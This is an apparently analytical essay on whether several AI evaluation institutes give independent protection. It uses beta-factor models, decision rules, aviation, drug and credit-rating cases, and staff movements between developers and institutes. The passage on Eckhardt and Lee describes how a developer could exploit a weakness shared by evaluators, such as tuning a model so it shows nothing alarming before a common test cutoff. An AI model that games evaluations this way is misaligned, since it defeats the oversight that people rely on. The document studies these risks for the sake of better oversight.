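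Ghanem treats sharing as a matter of degree and independence as a relation between two checkers, so one checker can be independent of a second but closely tied to a third. He also warns against judging independence by an organization chart. Under the engineering standard he discusses, a reviewer is independent if it is technically, managerially and financially separate from the developer. Two organizations could meet all three criteria and still use the same AI model, with the same blind spots. Similarly, ten institutes can answer to ten governments and run identical tests. Critics therefore have to make their argument for particular institutes and particular inputs, and its strength will vary.

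A more serious objection is that people with the same training often disagree. Two evaluators who once worked at the same AI company may hold opposite views of its safety practices, and one may have left because of those practices. If shared experience doesn't lead experts to the same opinions, influencing a common source of experts may achieve little.

The students in Knight and Leveson's experiment wrote very different programs, ranging from 327 to 1,004 lines. In their reply to critics, Knight and Leveson add that different faults could cause failures on the same input, even faults in seemingly unrelated parts of the programs. People can therefore approach a problem differently and argue about it at length, yet be unable to catch each other's mistakes, so visible disagreement among evaluators does not prove that they would disagree about an important flaw.

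The answer is incomplete, because the strength of the objection depends on the input. The argument that influence on a supplier becomes influence on all its users is most convincing for tests and least convincing for experts. A faulty test suite misleads everyone who runs it, whatever they think of the people who wrote it. A shared professional outlook has a much weaker influence, and a stubborn official can reject it.

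A shared supplier may also be harder to influence than the critics assume. An evaluation firm that serves ten institutes has ten customers who might notice a change in its work, and it could lose them all over one scandal. A small firm with a single government client has less to lose. But a developer would gain more by influencing the larger firm and could afford to spend more on it. Having ten customers is also a safeguard only if some of them check the firm's work, and an institute that could easily do that might not need the firm.

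Finally, a second check that falls far short of independence may add little protection, but it can still be worth having. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reviews decades of research on software written in several versions. It finds clear evidence that the method improves reliability, but no agreement on how much, and adds that complete independence rarely if ever occurs in practice.

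How much protection remains also depends on what happens when the checks disagree. Most of the software research assumes a majority vote, in which the wrong answer wins if more than half of the programs make the same mistake. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, no more than eight of the 27 programs ever failed on the same input, so at least 19 were right each time. Anyone who investigated every disagreement would have had a warning whenever a program failed. People who favor having many regulators rely on this any-alarm rule, which can withstand a good deal of correlation.

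However, the comparison makes AI oversight look better than it is. It assumes 27 capable checkers, while perhaps only a few institutes can test an advanced model in depth. Some groups of three programs also failed together. And when checkers disagree, someone must work out which side is right. Knight and Leveson had a trusted reference program for this, but AI institutes have nothing like it.

### How regulators differ from programs

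Unlike programs, regulators respond to incentives. An institute that exposes a dangerous model gets credit for it, so it has a reason to look where others have not. If its staff suspect that a shared test suite is too lenient, they can write a new one or hire an expert from another field. Overlap that seems serious might therefore shrink if an institute had a motive to reduce it.

Incentives can also increase the overlap. An institute that contradicts its peers risks embarrassment if it is wrong, so its staff may prefer to stay close to what others have published. AI institutes also read one another's reports and sometimes test models together, unlike the students in Knight and Leveson's experiment, who were kept apart.

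Contact has benefits too. Littlewood and colleagues report that Boeing decided against using several versions of the software for its 777 airliner, because keeping the versions separate would have restricted communication between its software and system engineers. That communication was an important defence against mistakes in the requirements. Institutes that stopped discussing their methods to stay independent would lose a similar defence.

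Eckhardt and Lee assume that inputs arrive at random, so a rare input on which most programs fail does little harm on average. A developer that wants to escape scrutiny can search for a weakness that most institutes share and exploit it repeatedly, so the weakness matters far more than its average frequency suggests. For example, if the developer learned that every institute stopped its tests after the same number of steps, it could make sure that a model showed nothing alarming before that point.

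The shared failures in these experiments were also honest mistakes. Nobody pressured the students to get the geometry wrong or rewarded the agents for doing so. The experiments therefore offer no evidence that separate regulators would yield to the same pressure. To show that, critics need evidence that developers influence the suppliers and that regulators' findings change as a result.

Access to models is a special case because the developer supplies it and can threaten every institute with the same loss without an intermediary. But threatening them directly restores the risk that one of them will reveal it. A developer could avoid that risk by tightening its standard terms for all outside testers at once and giving an ordinary commercial reason. Every institute would then see less of the model without having an improper request to report.

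## How much protection survives partial correlation

Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that separate checks can fail together, but not how much protection a network of regulators would lose as a result. Nuclear engineers have a simple model for this kind of question. The probabilities used here are illustrative. Estimating them for real institutes would require records of the flaws that several institutes had missed. These examples show which quantities matter most and why the answer depends on the rule that turns the regulators' findings into a decision.

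### The beta-factor model

In a nuclear plant, one person's mistake can cause a common-mode failure. *Modeling of Multiple Sequential Failures During Testing, Maintenance and Calibration* (Samanta and Mitra, 1981) gives the example of an operator who tests a reactor's backup water pumps one after another and leaves the valves closed on every one.

The engineer K. N. Fleming published a model for such failures in 1975. It divides a component's failures into those that affect it alone and those that disable the whole group, and the beta factor is the share of the second kind. According to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), this is still the default model in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers the safety of electronic control systems.

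Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, apply the model to AI systems that audit other AI systems. It can also describe a network of AI institutes. Suppose several institutes test a dangerous model. An institute fails if it doesn't report the danger, whether its staff missed it or someone persuaded them to keep quiet. The calculation uses three probabilities:

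- *p* is the chance that any one institute fails;
- *c* is the chance that a shared cause makes all of them fail;
- *q* is the chance that an institute fails when the shared cause is absent.

These are linked by *p* = *c* + (1 − *c*)*q*, and the beta factor is *c*/*p*. If there are *n* institutes, the chance that all of them fail is:

*c* + (1 − *c*)*q*ⁿ

If five institutes each fail 20% of the time and their failures are independent, all five fail together in 0.032% of cases, or about one in 3,000. If a shared cause instead disables all five in 5% of cases, the beta factor is 0.25, and *q* must be about 15.8% to keep each institute's overall failure rate at 20%. All five then fail together in about 5.0% of cases, which is some 150 times as often as under independence but a quarter as often as a single institute fails.

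| Number of institutes | All fail, if independent | All fail, with a 5% shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 7.4% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 5.4% |
| 5 | 0.032% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 5.0% |

The second institute provides most of the benefit, and any after the third add almost none, because the shared weakness keeps the risk from falling below 5% however many institutes there are. Two institutes that shared nothing would do better than any number that shared this weakness, since both would fail in only 4% of cases.

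An outsider can therefore be valuable even if it isn't very good. A sixth institute that misses half of all dangers but shares nothing with the other five would halve the network's risk from 5% to 2.5%, whereas another institute like the first five would leave it at 5%. This supports Dung and Mai's advice to favour safety techniques that fail in different circumstances from the others.

A network's "effective number" of independent members can overstate its protection. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate this number with a formula from survey sampling, *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), where *ρ* is the correlation between any two members' failures. In the example, *ρ* is 0.21, so five institutes count as 2.7. But the chance that all five miss a danger is higher than the chance that two independent institutes both miss it. The formula measures how much the group's average opinion varies, not whether at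 least one member will speak up.

### How the decision rule changes the result

The calculations so far assume an any-alarm rule, which fits a network where each member can publish a warning and someone acts on it. A joint committee that votes on whether a model is dangerous follows a majority rule. Mutual recognition, in which every country accepts an approval granted by any other, follows a weakest-link rule, as does a system that lets developers choose their tester and rely on the result everywhere.

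| Rule for five institutes | A dangerous model gets through if | Independent failures | 5% shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any-alarm | All five fail | 0.03% | 5.0% |
| Majority | At least three fail | 5.8% | 7.9% |
| Weakest-link | At least one fails | 67% | 60% |

Correlation reduces protection most under the any-alarm rule, because that rule gains the most from independence. A majority vote loses less, because three of five institutes will fail at the same time fairly often even if they are independent.

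Under the weakest-link rule, correlation helps because, although each institute still fails 20% of the time, more of the failures fall on the same cases, so all five get it right more often. This improvement is small compared with the harm the rule does. A single institute would let through 20% of dangerous models, while five that recognize one another's approvals would let through 60%, and ten would let through 83%.

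Whoever combines the findings can also fail. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) uses a beta factor to model three AI agents that decide by a two-out-of-three vote, and includes the chance that the voting mechanism breaks down. Adding agents can't reduce that risk. In the example of the five institutes, suppose the officials who receive their warnings fail to act 3% of the time. The risk under the any-alarm rule then rises from 5.0% to 7.9%, however many institutes there are.

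The table counts only missed dangers, but the any-alarm rule also increases false alarms. If each institute wrongly condemns a safe model 5% of the time, and these errors are independent, at least one of the five will raise a false alarm about 23% of the time. A government could require two institutes to agree before it acts, which would cut this to about 2%. If the institutes' failures to report danger were independent, this requirement would raise the risk of missing a danger about twentyfold, from 0.03% to 0.7%. With the shared cause, the risk rises only from 5.0% to 5.3%, because the shared weakness already accounts for most of it.

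### When the shared influence is weaker

The beta-factor model assumes that the shared cause defeats every institute. That is reasonable for a faulty test suite they all use, but less so for a respected adviser whom some may ignore.

*Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) examines a voting model in which each voter copies an outside "opinion leader" with some fixed probability and otherwise relies on private judgement. Suppose the leader is an expert who is right 80% of the time, and the voters are institutes that are also right 80% of the time when they judge for themselves. If the institutes copy the expert 30% of the time, each still has a 56% chance of being right when the expert is wrong, so the majority in a very large group would almost certainly be right. If they copy the expert 40% of the time, that chance falls to 48%, and the majority in such a group would almost certainly be wrong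 whenever the expert was.

Under Karge's condition, the tipping point for these institutes comes when they copy the expert 37.5% of the time. This threshold matters less in a small network, where the risk rises gradually and even occasional copying can do some harm. Five institutes that vote by majority would get the answer wrong in 9.5% of cases if they copied the expert 30% of the time, and in 11.9% if they copied the expert 40% of the time.

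Even an accurate measure of how often any two institutes fail together would not be enough to predict how well the whole network performs. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) reviews research showing that groups with the same correlation between each pair of voters can differ widely in how often the majority is right.

Suppose instead that no shared cause ever disables all five institutes, but that some dangers are harder to find than others, as in Eckhardt and Lee's theory. If difficulty follows a beta distribution with parameters 0.75 and 3 (unrelated to the beta factor), each institute still fails in 20% of cases and any given pair still fails together in 7.4%. All five now fail together in only 1.2% of cases instead of 5.0%, but a majority fails in 13% instead of 7.9%.

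The 5% floor therefore comes from assuming a cause that always defeats every institute, not from correlation alone. If the overlap comes from hard cases instead, adding institutes still helps under the any-alarm rule. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that their version leaves out hard cases, because it assumes that auditors with no shared components fail independently.

### Competence against independence

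These calculations leave out the benefits of sharing. If five institutes pool their best experts, each may become better at finding dangers, but all of them will share those experts' blind spots.

Suppose pooling experts halves each institute's failure rate from 20% to 10% but doubles the beta factor from 0.25 to 0.5. The chance of a shared failure is the failure rate times the beta factor, so it stays at 5%.

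| Rule for five institutes | Before pooling experts | After pooling experts |
|---|---|---|
| Any-alarm | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Majority | 7.9% | 5.1% |
| Weakest-link | 60% | 28% |

Under the any-alarm rule, pooling experts has made each institute twice as reliable but the network no safer. The network would be safer only if pooling cut the failure rate by a larger factor than it raised the beta factor. If the beta factor had tripled to 0.75, the network's risk would have risen to 7.5%. If the institutes had shared nothing before, pooling would have raised the risk from 0.03% to 5%. Pooling does make a joint committee safer, and it makes a system of mutual recognition much safer.

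Samanta and Mitra concluded that engineers often do better to make each component more reliable than to try to reduce the dependence between components. They compared two components that each fail once in 1,000 uses with three that each fail once in 100. If failures are independent, all the components in either arrangement fail together once in a million uses. They then varied a dependence factor, which runs from 0 when failures are independent to 1 when one failure guarantees the rest. The two more reliable components were safer once this factor exceeded 0.032, as it usually does in real systems.

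They also tried to measure dependence between human errors, using reports of mistakes in testing and calibration at nuclear plants. Of 111 mistakes, 95 affected a single channel of equipment and 16 affected several. They estimated dependence factors of about 0.2 for systems with two components, 0.3 for three and 0.4 for four, compared with roughly 0.1 for hardware faults. On these figures, adding a fourth component made complete failure slightly more likely, because the added dependence outweighed the extra backup.

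The figures are weak evidence about regulators. The reports did not record how often operators had done the same work correctly, so Samanta and Mitra had to assume an error rate of 1%, and they admit to taking "significant liberties" with the data. They also studied operators who repeat a task on one component after another, and institutes with separate staff may well be less dependent on one another than those repeated tasks are. Preferring competence is sound advice for institutes whose failures already overlap and whose overlap would be hard to reduce, but it could harm institutes that are still largely independent.

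### What the model leaves out

All five institutes in the example are equally capable, but real AI institutes differ greatly in staff and funding. Suppose only two of the five can test a model in depth and the other three miss 90% of dangers. Even if their failures are independent, all five will fail in 2.9% of cases, about 90 times as often as five capable institutes would. With the 5% shared cause, the figure rises to 6.7%.

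The model also leaves out the order in which institutes report. Samanta and Mitra distinguish a common cause from outside a group from a failure that starts with one member and spreads. An operator who makes a mistake on the first component may repeat it on all the others, but a mistake on the last one affects no others. Something similar could happen among institutes that read one another's reports, and a developer would then gain more from influencing the first institute to report than the last.

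The most serious omission is that a developer will look for the cheapest target that works, whereas the shared cause strikes at random. Suppose winning over the five institutes would cost £5 million, £10 million, £20 million, £30 million and £40 million respectively, and all five rely on an evaluation firm that would cost £25 million to win over.

| Rule | Cheapest way to get a dangerous model through | Cost with the shared firm | Cost without it |
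|---|---|---|---|
| Any-alarm | Win over the firm, or otherwise all five institutes | £25 million | £105 million |
| Majority | Win over the firm, or otherwise the three cheapest institutes | £25 million | £35 million |
| Weakest-link | Win over the cheapest institute | £5 million | £5 million |

With a strategic developer, the chance of a shared failure depends on the developer's incentives instead of staying fixed at 5%. If hiding a danger were worth more than £25 million in one case in five, and the developer paid the firm every time, the shared cause would occur in 20% of cases. Under the any-alarm rule, the five institutes would then give no more protection than the single institute in the original example. Replacing the shared firm with five separate ones that were no easier to influence than the institutes would cost the developer about four times as much. Under the weakest-link rule,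 the developer would go to the cheapest institute, so replacing the firm would make no difference and the small advantage from correlation would also disappear.

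## What happened in aviation, medicines and credit ratings

The five institutes in the earlier examples were imaginary, but aviation, medicines and finance offer real cases in which several bodies judged the same product, or could have: the Boeing 737 MAX airliner, the sleeping pill thalidomide, and the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis. All three are famous because they ended badly, so we can't use them to estimate how often a second check succeeds. Regulators who correct a colleague's mistake get little attention, and so do those who hold back a good product for no reason. But investigators and historians have documented these three cases closely enough to trace how one body missed a danger and whether another caught it.

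### How one approval of the 737 MAX served many countries

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. On 29 October 2018 a MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia, and on 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa. The crashes killed 346 people. In both, flight-control software called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down when it should not have.

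The FAA had left much of the certification work to Boeing. US law lets it delegate approvals to a manufacturer's own engineers, and most aviation authorities do something similar. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities, accepts that delegation can be safe if the regulator stays closely involved, but finds that the FAA did not. The FAA office supervising Boeing had too few specialists, and some of its engineers knew little about key parts of the design. Boeing made MCAS much more aggressive during development, but the certification documents did not keep up. The FAA therefore knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's proposals for itself. The review also cites reports of undue pressure on the Boeing engineers who were making decisions on the FAA's behalf.

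Other authorities relied on the FAA in turn. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had also approved the MAX. According to AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021), its director, Patrick Ky, later told the European Parliament that a 2011 agreement with the United States had steadily reduced EASA's part in projects the FAA approved. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* describes the FAA's "long-established primacy" among the world's aviation bodies.

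The input that regulators shared was the FAA's approval, which depended heavily on Boeing's own work. This was close to a weakest-link rule, since a mistake by the FAA could put the aircraft into service almost everywhere.

### Who grounded the aircraft first

No authority grounded the MAX after the first crash. In November 2018 the FAA ordered changes to the flight manual so that pilots would know how to respond. Its Boeing office also reviewed its own handling of MCAS, using the same rules it had used the first time. Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure report in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that the office concluded in a February 2019 draft that Boeing had broken no rules.

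After the second crash, authorities stopped agreeing within a day.

| March 2019 | Authority | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | China | Ordered its airlines to stop flying their 96 MAX aircraft, about a quarter of all those delivered |
| 11 | Indonesia, Mongolia | Suspended flights, in Indonesia's case nine hours after China |
| 11 | United States | Told other countries that the MAX was still fit to fly |
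| 12 | Australia, Britain, the EU, India, Singapore and others | Grounded the MAX or closed their airspace to it |
| 12 | Canada, United States | Canada's transport minister called a grounding premature, and the FAA saw no basis for one |
| 13 | Canada, then the United States | Grounded the MAX |
| 14 | Japan, Mexico, Russia | Banned it |

The United States acted late, though not last. Its decision mattered more than most countries' because it had certified the aircraft and its airlines flew 74 of the 387 in service.

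EASA had no better data than the FAA on 12 March, but it treated the missing information as a reason to stop flights. It said that the crash resembled the Lion Air accident, that it had no direct access to the investigation, and that two fatal accidents within six months were very unusual for a new aircraft. The FAA took the lack of information as a reason to let flights continue, and pointed out that no foreign authority had sent it data that would justify a grounding.

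When the FAA changed its mind, much of the new evidence came from Boeing. On the morning of 13 March, Boeing staff called Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of safety, and showed him the flight paths of both aircraft overlaid. They also told him that a part found in the wreckage was in the position that allows MCAS to activate. Bahrami told the House committee's staff that he walked straight to the acting administrator's office and said the fleet had to be grounded. Newly refined satellite data supported the same conclusion.

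China may have had political reasons to move before an American agency, but Singapore, Britain and the EU, all on good terms with Washington, followed within about a day. Like China, they could close their own airspace without asking anyone. EASA could even bind foreign airlines. Its directive *Boeing 737-8 and 737-9 (MAX) Aeroplanes* (2021), which replaced its order of 12 March, applies to every non-European airline that holds an EASA certificate.

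### The separate European review

Before the MAX could fly in Europe again, EASA did the work it had largely left to the FAA when the aircraft was first certified. AIN reports that the agency stressed it had tested the aircraft itself, in the air and in simulators. According to Airport Technology, Ky told the European Parliament that a team of 20 had spent almost 20 months on the review. EASA cleared the aircraft on 27 January 2021, about two months after the FAA published its final approval.

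EASA eventually required the same modifications as the FAA, according to AVweb's *EASA Approves 737 MAX Return To Service*. Two careful reviews may have reached the right answer, or they may have used much the same information, since EASA describes its assessment as independent but says it worked closely with the FAA and Boeing. Even with matching results, EASA's review was not necessarily superfluous, because EASA was pressing for changes while Boeing was still redesigning the software, and its demands may have shaped what the FAA later approved.

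AI developers release new models every few months, so an institute that spent 20 months on such a review would publish its findings after customers had stopped using the model.

### Thalidomide and the US Food and Drug Administration

The German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide in 1957 as a sedative with supposedly no side effects, and pregnant women took it for morning sickness. It caused severe birth defects. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) reports more than 2,500 affected babies in Germany and 17 in the United States, where the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) never approved the drug.

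By then thalidomide was on sale in more than 20 countries, according to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*. Not all of those countries had necessarily found it safe, since Britain, for one, did not yet require any public body to check a new medicine before it went on sale. Sales in one country still served as reassurance in the next. When the FDA asked about use in pregnancy, the American licensee, Richardson-Merrell, replied that any problem would already have shown up in a drug so widely used.

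Richardson-Merrell applied to the FDA in September 1960. Supervisors there gave the file to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the agency on 1 August, because they thought a sleeping pill would be an easy case for a newcomer. The FDA has published her oral history, which lets readers judge how much her refusal owed to the law, her colleagues, the evidence she demanded and luck.

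The law gave her limited help. A drug was approved automatically if the FDA raised no objection within 60 days. But the company could not market it before then, and the FDA could stop the clock by declaring the application incomplete and listing the faults. A chemist, a pharmacologist and a medical officer each reviewed the file, and any of them could hold it up, so the FDA had an any-alarm rule inside a single agency. All three reviewers found problems with this application.

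They also had different knowledge. The chemist, Lee Geismar, had trained in Germany and found mistakes in the company's translations of German studies. The pharmacologist worked in another building and wondered whether the drug looked harmless in animals only because they absorbed so little of it. Kelsey, who had once studied the effects of quinine on embryos, handled the human studies. She later regretted that the three worked so far apart, because it made teamwork difficult. But the distance also made them less likely to talk one another out of an objection.

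They all had contact with industry. The FDA paid doctors poorly and often lost them to drug companies, and before Kelsey's time reviewers had commonly lunched with company representatives at expensive restaurants. Richardson-Merrell called her repeatedly to say it wanted the drug on sale before Christmas, when sedatives sold best. She expected such pressure and treated it as part of the job.

She first objected to the quality of the evidence. The application contained about 30 doctors' reports, many of which read more like testimonials than scientific studies. She asked for better reports before anyone at the FDA had heard that the drug did harm. The first 60 days ended in November 1960. The earliest warning she saw was a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about nerve damage in long-term users, published on 31 December.

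Kelsey then came across the letter by chance while browsing the journal, which had arrived weeks late. She and her colleagues reasoned that a drug that damaged adults' nerves after a few months might harm a fetus exposed for just as long, and they asked for evidence that it was safe in pregnancy. The company had studied the drug only in late pregnancy. It refused to do a new study but offered to print a warning. The two sides were still arguing in November 1961, when a German paediatrician linked the drug to birth defects and Grünenthal withdrew it.

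Kelsey admits that the news surprised her, because the FDA's objections had been largely theoretical. She also suspects that the application was weak because the company expected no trouble with a drug already selling well in Europe. If the company had submitted studies that looked sound in September 1960, the FDA might have approved the drug before the letter appeared. The demand for evidence mattered most, since it delayed the drug when nobody at the FDA knew of any harm, but the delay was long enough because of luck.

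Her refusal did not protect patients in Europe, where the drug stayed on sale for more than a year after she first objected. It protected Americans only partly, because Richardson-Merrell had given thalidomide to more than 1,000 US doctors, supposedly for trials. The FDA knew of only 30 or 40 of these doctors, and later traced about ten of the American cases to those supplies.

Kelsey's account also describes a missed chance to use the difference between countries as evidence. A German investigator named Weicker, trying to explain the rise in deformities, asked American medical centres whether they had seen the same thing. Only one had, in Cincinnati, where Richardson-Merrell was based. But Weicker had been led to believe that thalidomide was on the US market, so he concluded that the drug could not be the cause. If he had known the FDA was still withholding approval, the low number of American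 cases would have suggested that thalidomide was the cause.

There were even earlier signs. Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* recounts that a Grünenthal employee gave samples to his pregnant wife in 1956, and their daughter was born without ears that Christmas.

### Credit ratings before 2008

Three rating agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch, dominated the rating of securities made from American home loans. A bank would pool thousands of mortgages and sell claims on the repayments in layers. Investors in the top layer were paid first, and the agencies usually gave that layer their highest rating, triple-A. Many pension funds and banks could hold such securities only if they were highly rated, or could keep less capital in reserve against them if they were.

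Credit rating agencies competed with one another, but the bank selling a security paid for its rating. The bank could ask several agencies for a preliminary view and hire the most generous. A strict agency lost the fee, and investors usually never learned its view. Because a security needed good ratings from only one or two agencies, the system worked much like a weakest-link rule, and each additional agency gave the bank another chance to find a lenient one. The same problem can arise when AI developers pay their evaluators.

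The agencies' models also shared a weakness. They relied on loan records from years when house prices had mostly risen, and on the assumption that mortgages in different parts of the country would seldom default together. This made the top layers look very safe, because a pool of a thousand loans is much less risky if the loans fail independently. When prices fell nationwide, borrowers across the country defaulted at the same time.

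The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which the US Congress set up to investigate the crisis, reported in 2011 that Moody's alone gave a triple-A rating to about 30 mortgage securities every working day in 2006 and eventually downgraded 83% of those it rated triple-A that year. The rating agencies also recognized the problem at about the same time. On 10 July 2007 Moody's downgraded 399 securities backed by subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with poor credit, and Standard & Poor's put 612 on review for a downgrade.

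None of the three agencies departed from the consensus in time to protect investors. The dissent came from a few fund managers who studied the underlying loans and bet against the securities. They had much of the same information as the agencies, but they would make money if the ratings were wrong. However, they could not withdraw a rating, and most investors continued to trust the agencies.

Companies also paid for ratings of their ordinary bonds, and those ratings proved far more reliable than the ratings of mortgage securities, so the payment model does not fully explain the failures. Corporate bonds were familiar products with decades of records behind them, and no single bank brought the agencies as many of them as the largest banks brought mortgage securities. Paying the rater probably did the most damage where the product was new and a few clients supplied much of the business, and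 both conditions hold for advanced AI.

### Telling capture from incompetence

Two inquiries into the 737 MAX examined many of the same events but explained them differently. The House committee's Democratic staff blamed "regulatory capture" at the FAA. The Joint Authorities Technical Review emphasized staff shortages, outdated guidance and poor communication.

Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, capture requires that regulation repeatedly shift towards the industry's interest and that the industry deliberately bring this about. There is some evidence of both. The House staff describe Boeing's efforts to play down MCAS to regulators. They also cite an investigation that had already found lax FAA oversight and flawed technical assumptions after a battery fire on an earlier Boeing aircraft, the 787. But an overstretched office could make the same mistakes without improper influence. Both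 explanations may be true, because an agency with too few specialists has to delegate more and is easier to mislead.

Career moves between industry and government are weaker evidence of capture than they look. Bahrami spent four years at a trade association that represents Boeing, but he was there for most of the certification and did not return to the FAA until four months after it ended.

The foreign authorities that accepted the FAA's approval need not have been captured. They took over another agency's mistake, which is shared error whatever caused the FAA to make it. Britain's failure over thalidomide was different, because it had no drug regulator to capture. The rating agencies came closest to correlated capture, because the same few banks rewarded all of them for generous ratings. But many economists with nothing to gain also failed to foresee how far house prices would fall, so some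 of the ratings would probably have been wrong even if investors, rather than banks, had paid for them.

### When a second body caught the mistake

EASA approved the MAX in 2017 with little work of its own, then grounded it in 2019 before the FAA did. It was the same organization, with the same legal independence, both times. But in 2019 it could act on evidence of a crash, which neither Boeing nor the FAA could keep from it. Kelsey's first doubts came from her own reading of the company's file, and her strongest later doubt came from a journal that the company did not control. How independent a second check is therefore depends on where it gets its evidence for a particular decision, and an organization's history or legal status is a poor guide to that.

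The burden of proof mattered as much. Kelsey and EASA could act on suspicion because they required evidence that the product was safe. The FAA waited two more days in March 2019 because it required evidence of danger before acting. An AI institute that must prove a model dangerous before it may object is in the same position as the FAA, and it would usually need the developer's help to find that proof.

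Access to documents also made a difference, because the foreign experts on the Joint Authorities Technical Review could hardly have examined the FAA's assessment of MCAS without Boeing's certification files. Once Boeing opened the files, the experts identified serious gaps in the assessment in about five months. They already knew which system to examine, so this does not prove that they would have found the flaw in 2017.

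In both successful cases, people elsewhere had already been harmed. China and EASA acted after two crashes, and Kelsey had evidence from European patients' symptoms. A regulator that waits can learn from countries that went ahead. That advantage shrinks when a company releases a product everywhere on the same day, as AI developers often do, and it disappears if only the company can see the damage.

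The regulators who disagreed with the others could also keep the product out of their own territory. An institute that tests AI models by agreement with developers has no such power, so its warning protects people only if a government or the developer acts on it.

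## Where the experts come from and who funds them

Testing an advanced AI model takes people who know how such models work, and many of them have worked for the companies that build them. If institutes in several countries recruit from this group, they may share its blind spots and loyalties, even if their legal powers are separate. The same could happen if one donor pays for much of the recruits' training.

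### How large the pool is

The national institutes are small. AISI had just over 30 staff in London in May 2024, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) put it at roughly 100 employees two years later, although AISI counts more than 100 technical staff alone. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) put the American institute at around a dozen people. In July 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* noted that AISI had more than three times CAISI's staff, which suggests CAISI had a few dozen.

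Hatheway (2026) writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2024* gave almost the same figure for North American universities in 2022, up from about 41% in 2011. Most of these graduates will never test a model for dangerous capabilities, so the figure is only a rough guide to the supply of evaluators. Hatheway also claims that most researchers who could evaluate the leading models work for the companies that make them. This is plausible, because people learn to build such models at those companies, but it is harder to measure.

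The British institute has recruited near the developers. Computer Weekly reported that the institute's San Francisco office, announced in 2024, would bring it closer to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic and give it better access to local talent.

The institutes do not all draw on the same people, though. AISI also hires from British intelligence agencies, a source that foreign institutes can't easily use. Xander Davies, an American who leads the team that attacks models' safeguards, joined after studying at Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. In GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, the former AISI adviser Peter Wallich says that slow and restrictive security vetting can keep experts without a long history of UK residence out of classified discussions. This makes recruitment harder, but it also makes the same people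 less likely to turn up at every institute.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns Britain and the United States. Staff lists from the Network's other eight members would show whether they recruit from the same companies.

### Who has moved between developers and institutes

At the top of the British and American institutes, links with developers are common.

| Person | Role in government oversight | Link to a developer |
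|---|---|---|
| Jade Leung | AISI's chief technology officer until September 2026, then vice-chair | Led the governance team at OpenAI |
| Geoffrey Irving and Chris Summerfield | AISI's chief scientist and research director | Between them, led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford |
| Ian Hogarth | AISI's chair | Invested early in Anthropic, then sold his stake |
| Adam Beaumont | AISI's interim director from September 2025 | None reported; came from the intelligence agency GCHQ |
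| Paul Christiano | CAISI's head of AI safety | Led work on model alignment at OpenAI |
| Collin Burns | Chosen to direct CAISI in April 2026, then dropped within days | Researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Chris Fall | CAISI's director from April to July 2026 | None reported; came from government and universities |
| Matt Clifford | Helped shape the British taskforce that became AISI | Joined Anthropic in September 2026 |

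OpenAI is the most frequent former employer in the table, and its former staff have held senior posts at both institutes. But the table lists only leaders, so it does not show where the rest of the staff came from. AISI says its technical staff come from industry, academic and nonprofit laboratories but does not give proportions. Having worked for a company is also weak evidence of loyalty to it.

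An institute can address an official's financial ties to a developer, but no rule can make the official forget former colleagues. Hogarth sold his Anthropic shares after joining, which ended his financial interest in the company at great personal cost. The Star reports that Anthropic's value had risen from about $4 billion at the start of 2023 to a possible $900 billion by May 2026.

The American government treated a tie to Anthropic as a disqualification. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department picked Burns to run CAISI but chose Fall while Burns was still being brought on board. According to Transformer, the White House removed Burns four days into the job, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic. Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?* relays a Washington Post report that officials acted after realizing where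 Burns had worked. Christiano, who came from OpenAI, was still at CAISI in July, so officials were not applying a general rule against people from developers.

Fall had no such tie, but he resigned after three months, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. By November the agency had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and still no permanent head, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). It had also stopped publishing its research, so even independent experts could not use the institute to raise an alarm.

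Moves from government to developers may matter more for correlated capture. Clifford prepared the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, where Britain launched its institute. Free Times' *Anthropic Names Matt Clifford Managing Director of International Affairs* (2026) describes his new job as leading the company's dealings with governments outside North America. One such hire gives a developer contacts and experience that it can use with many governments. Rishi Sunak, who created AISI as prime minister, has also taken a position at Anthropic. Neither man was a tester, and their moves are not evidence that anyone softened a report.

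Not everyone who leaves goes to a developer. When Leung stepped back from her full-time posts in September 2026, she took a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). By the end of November AISI also had new directors, who used that title when signing de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. An institute with so few senior people can change character within a year.

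### What the pay gap does to loyalty

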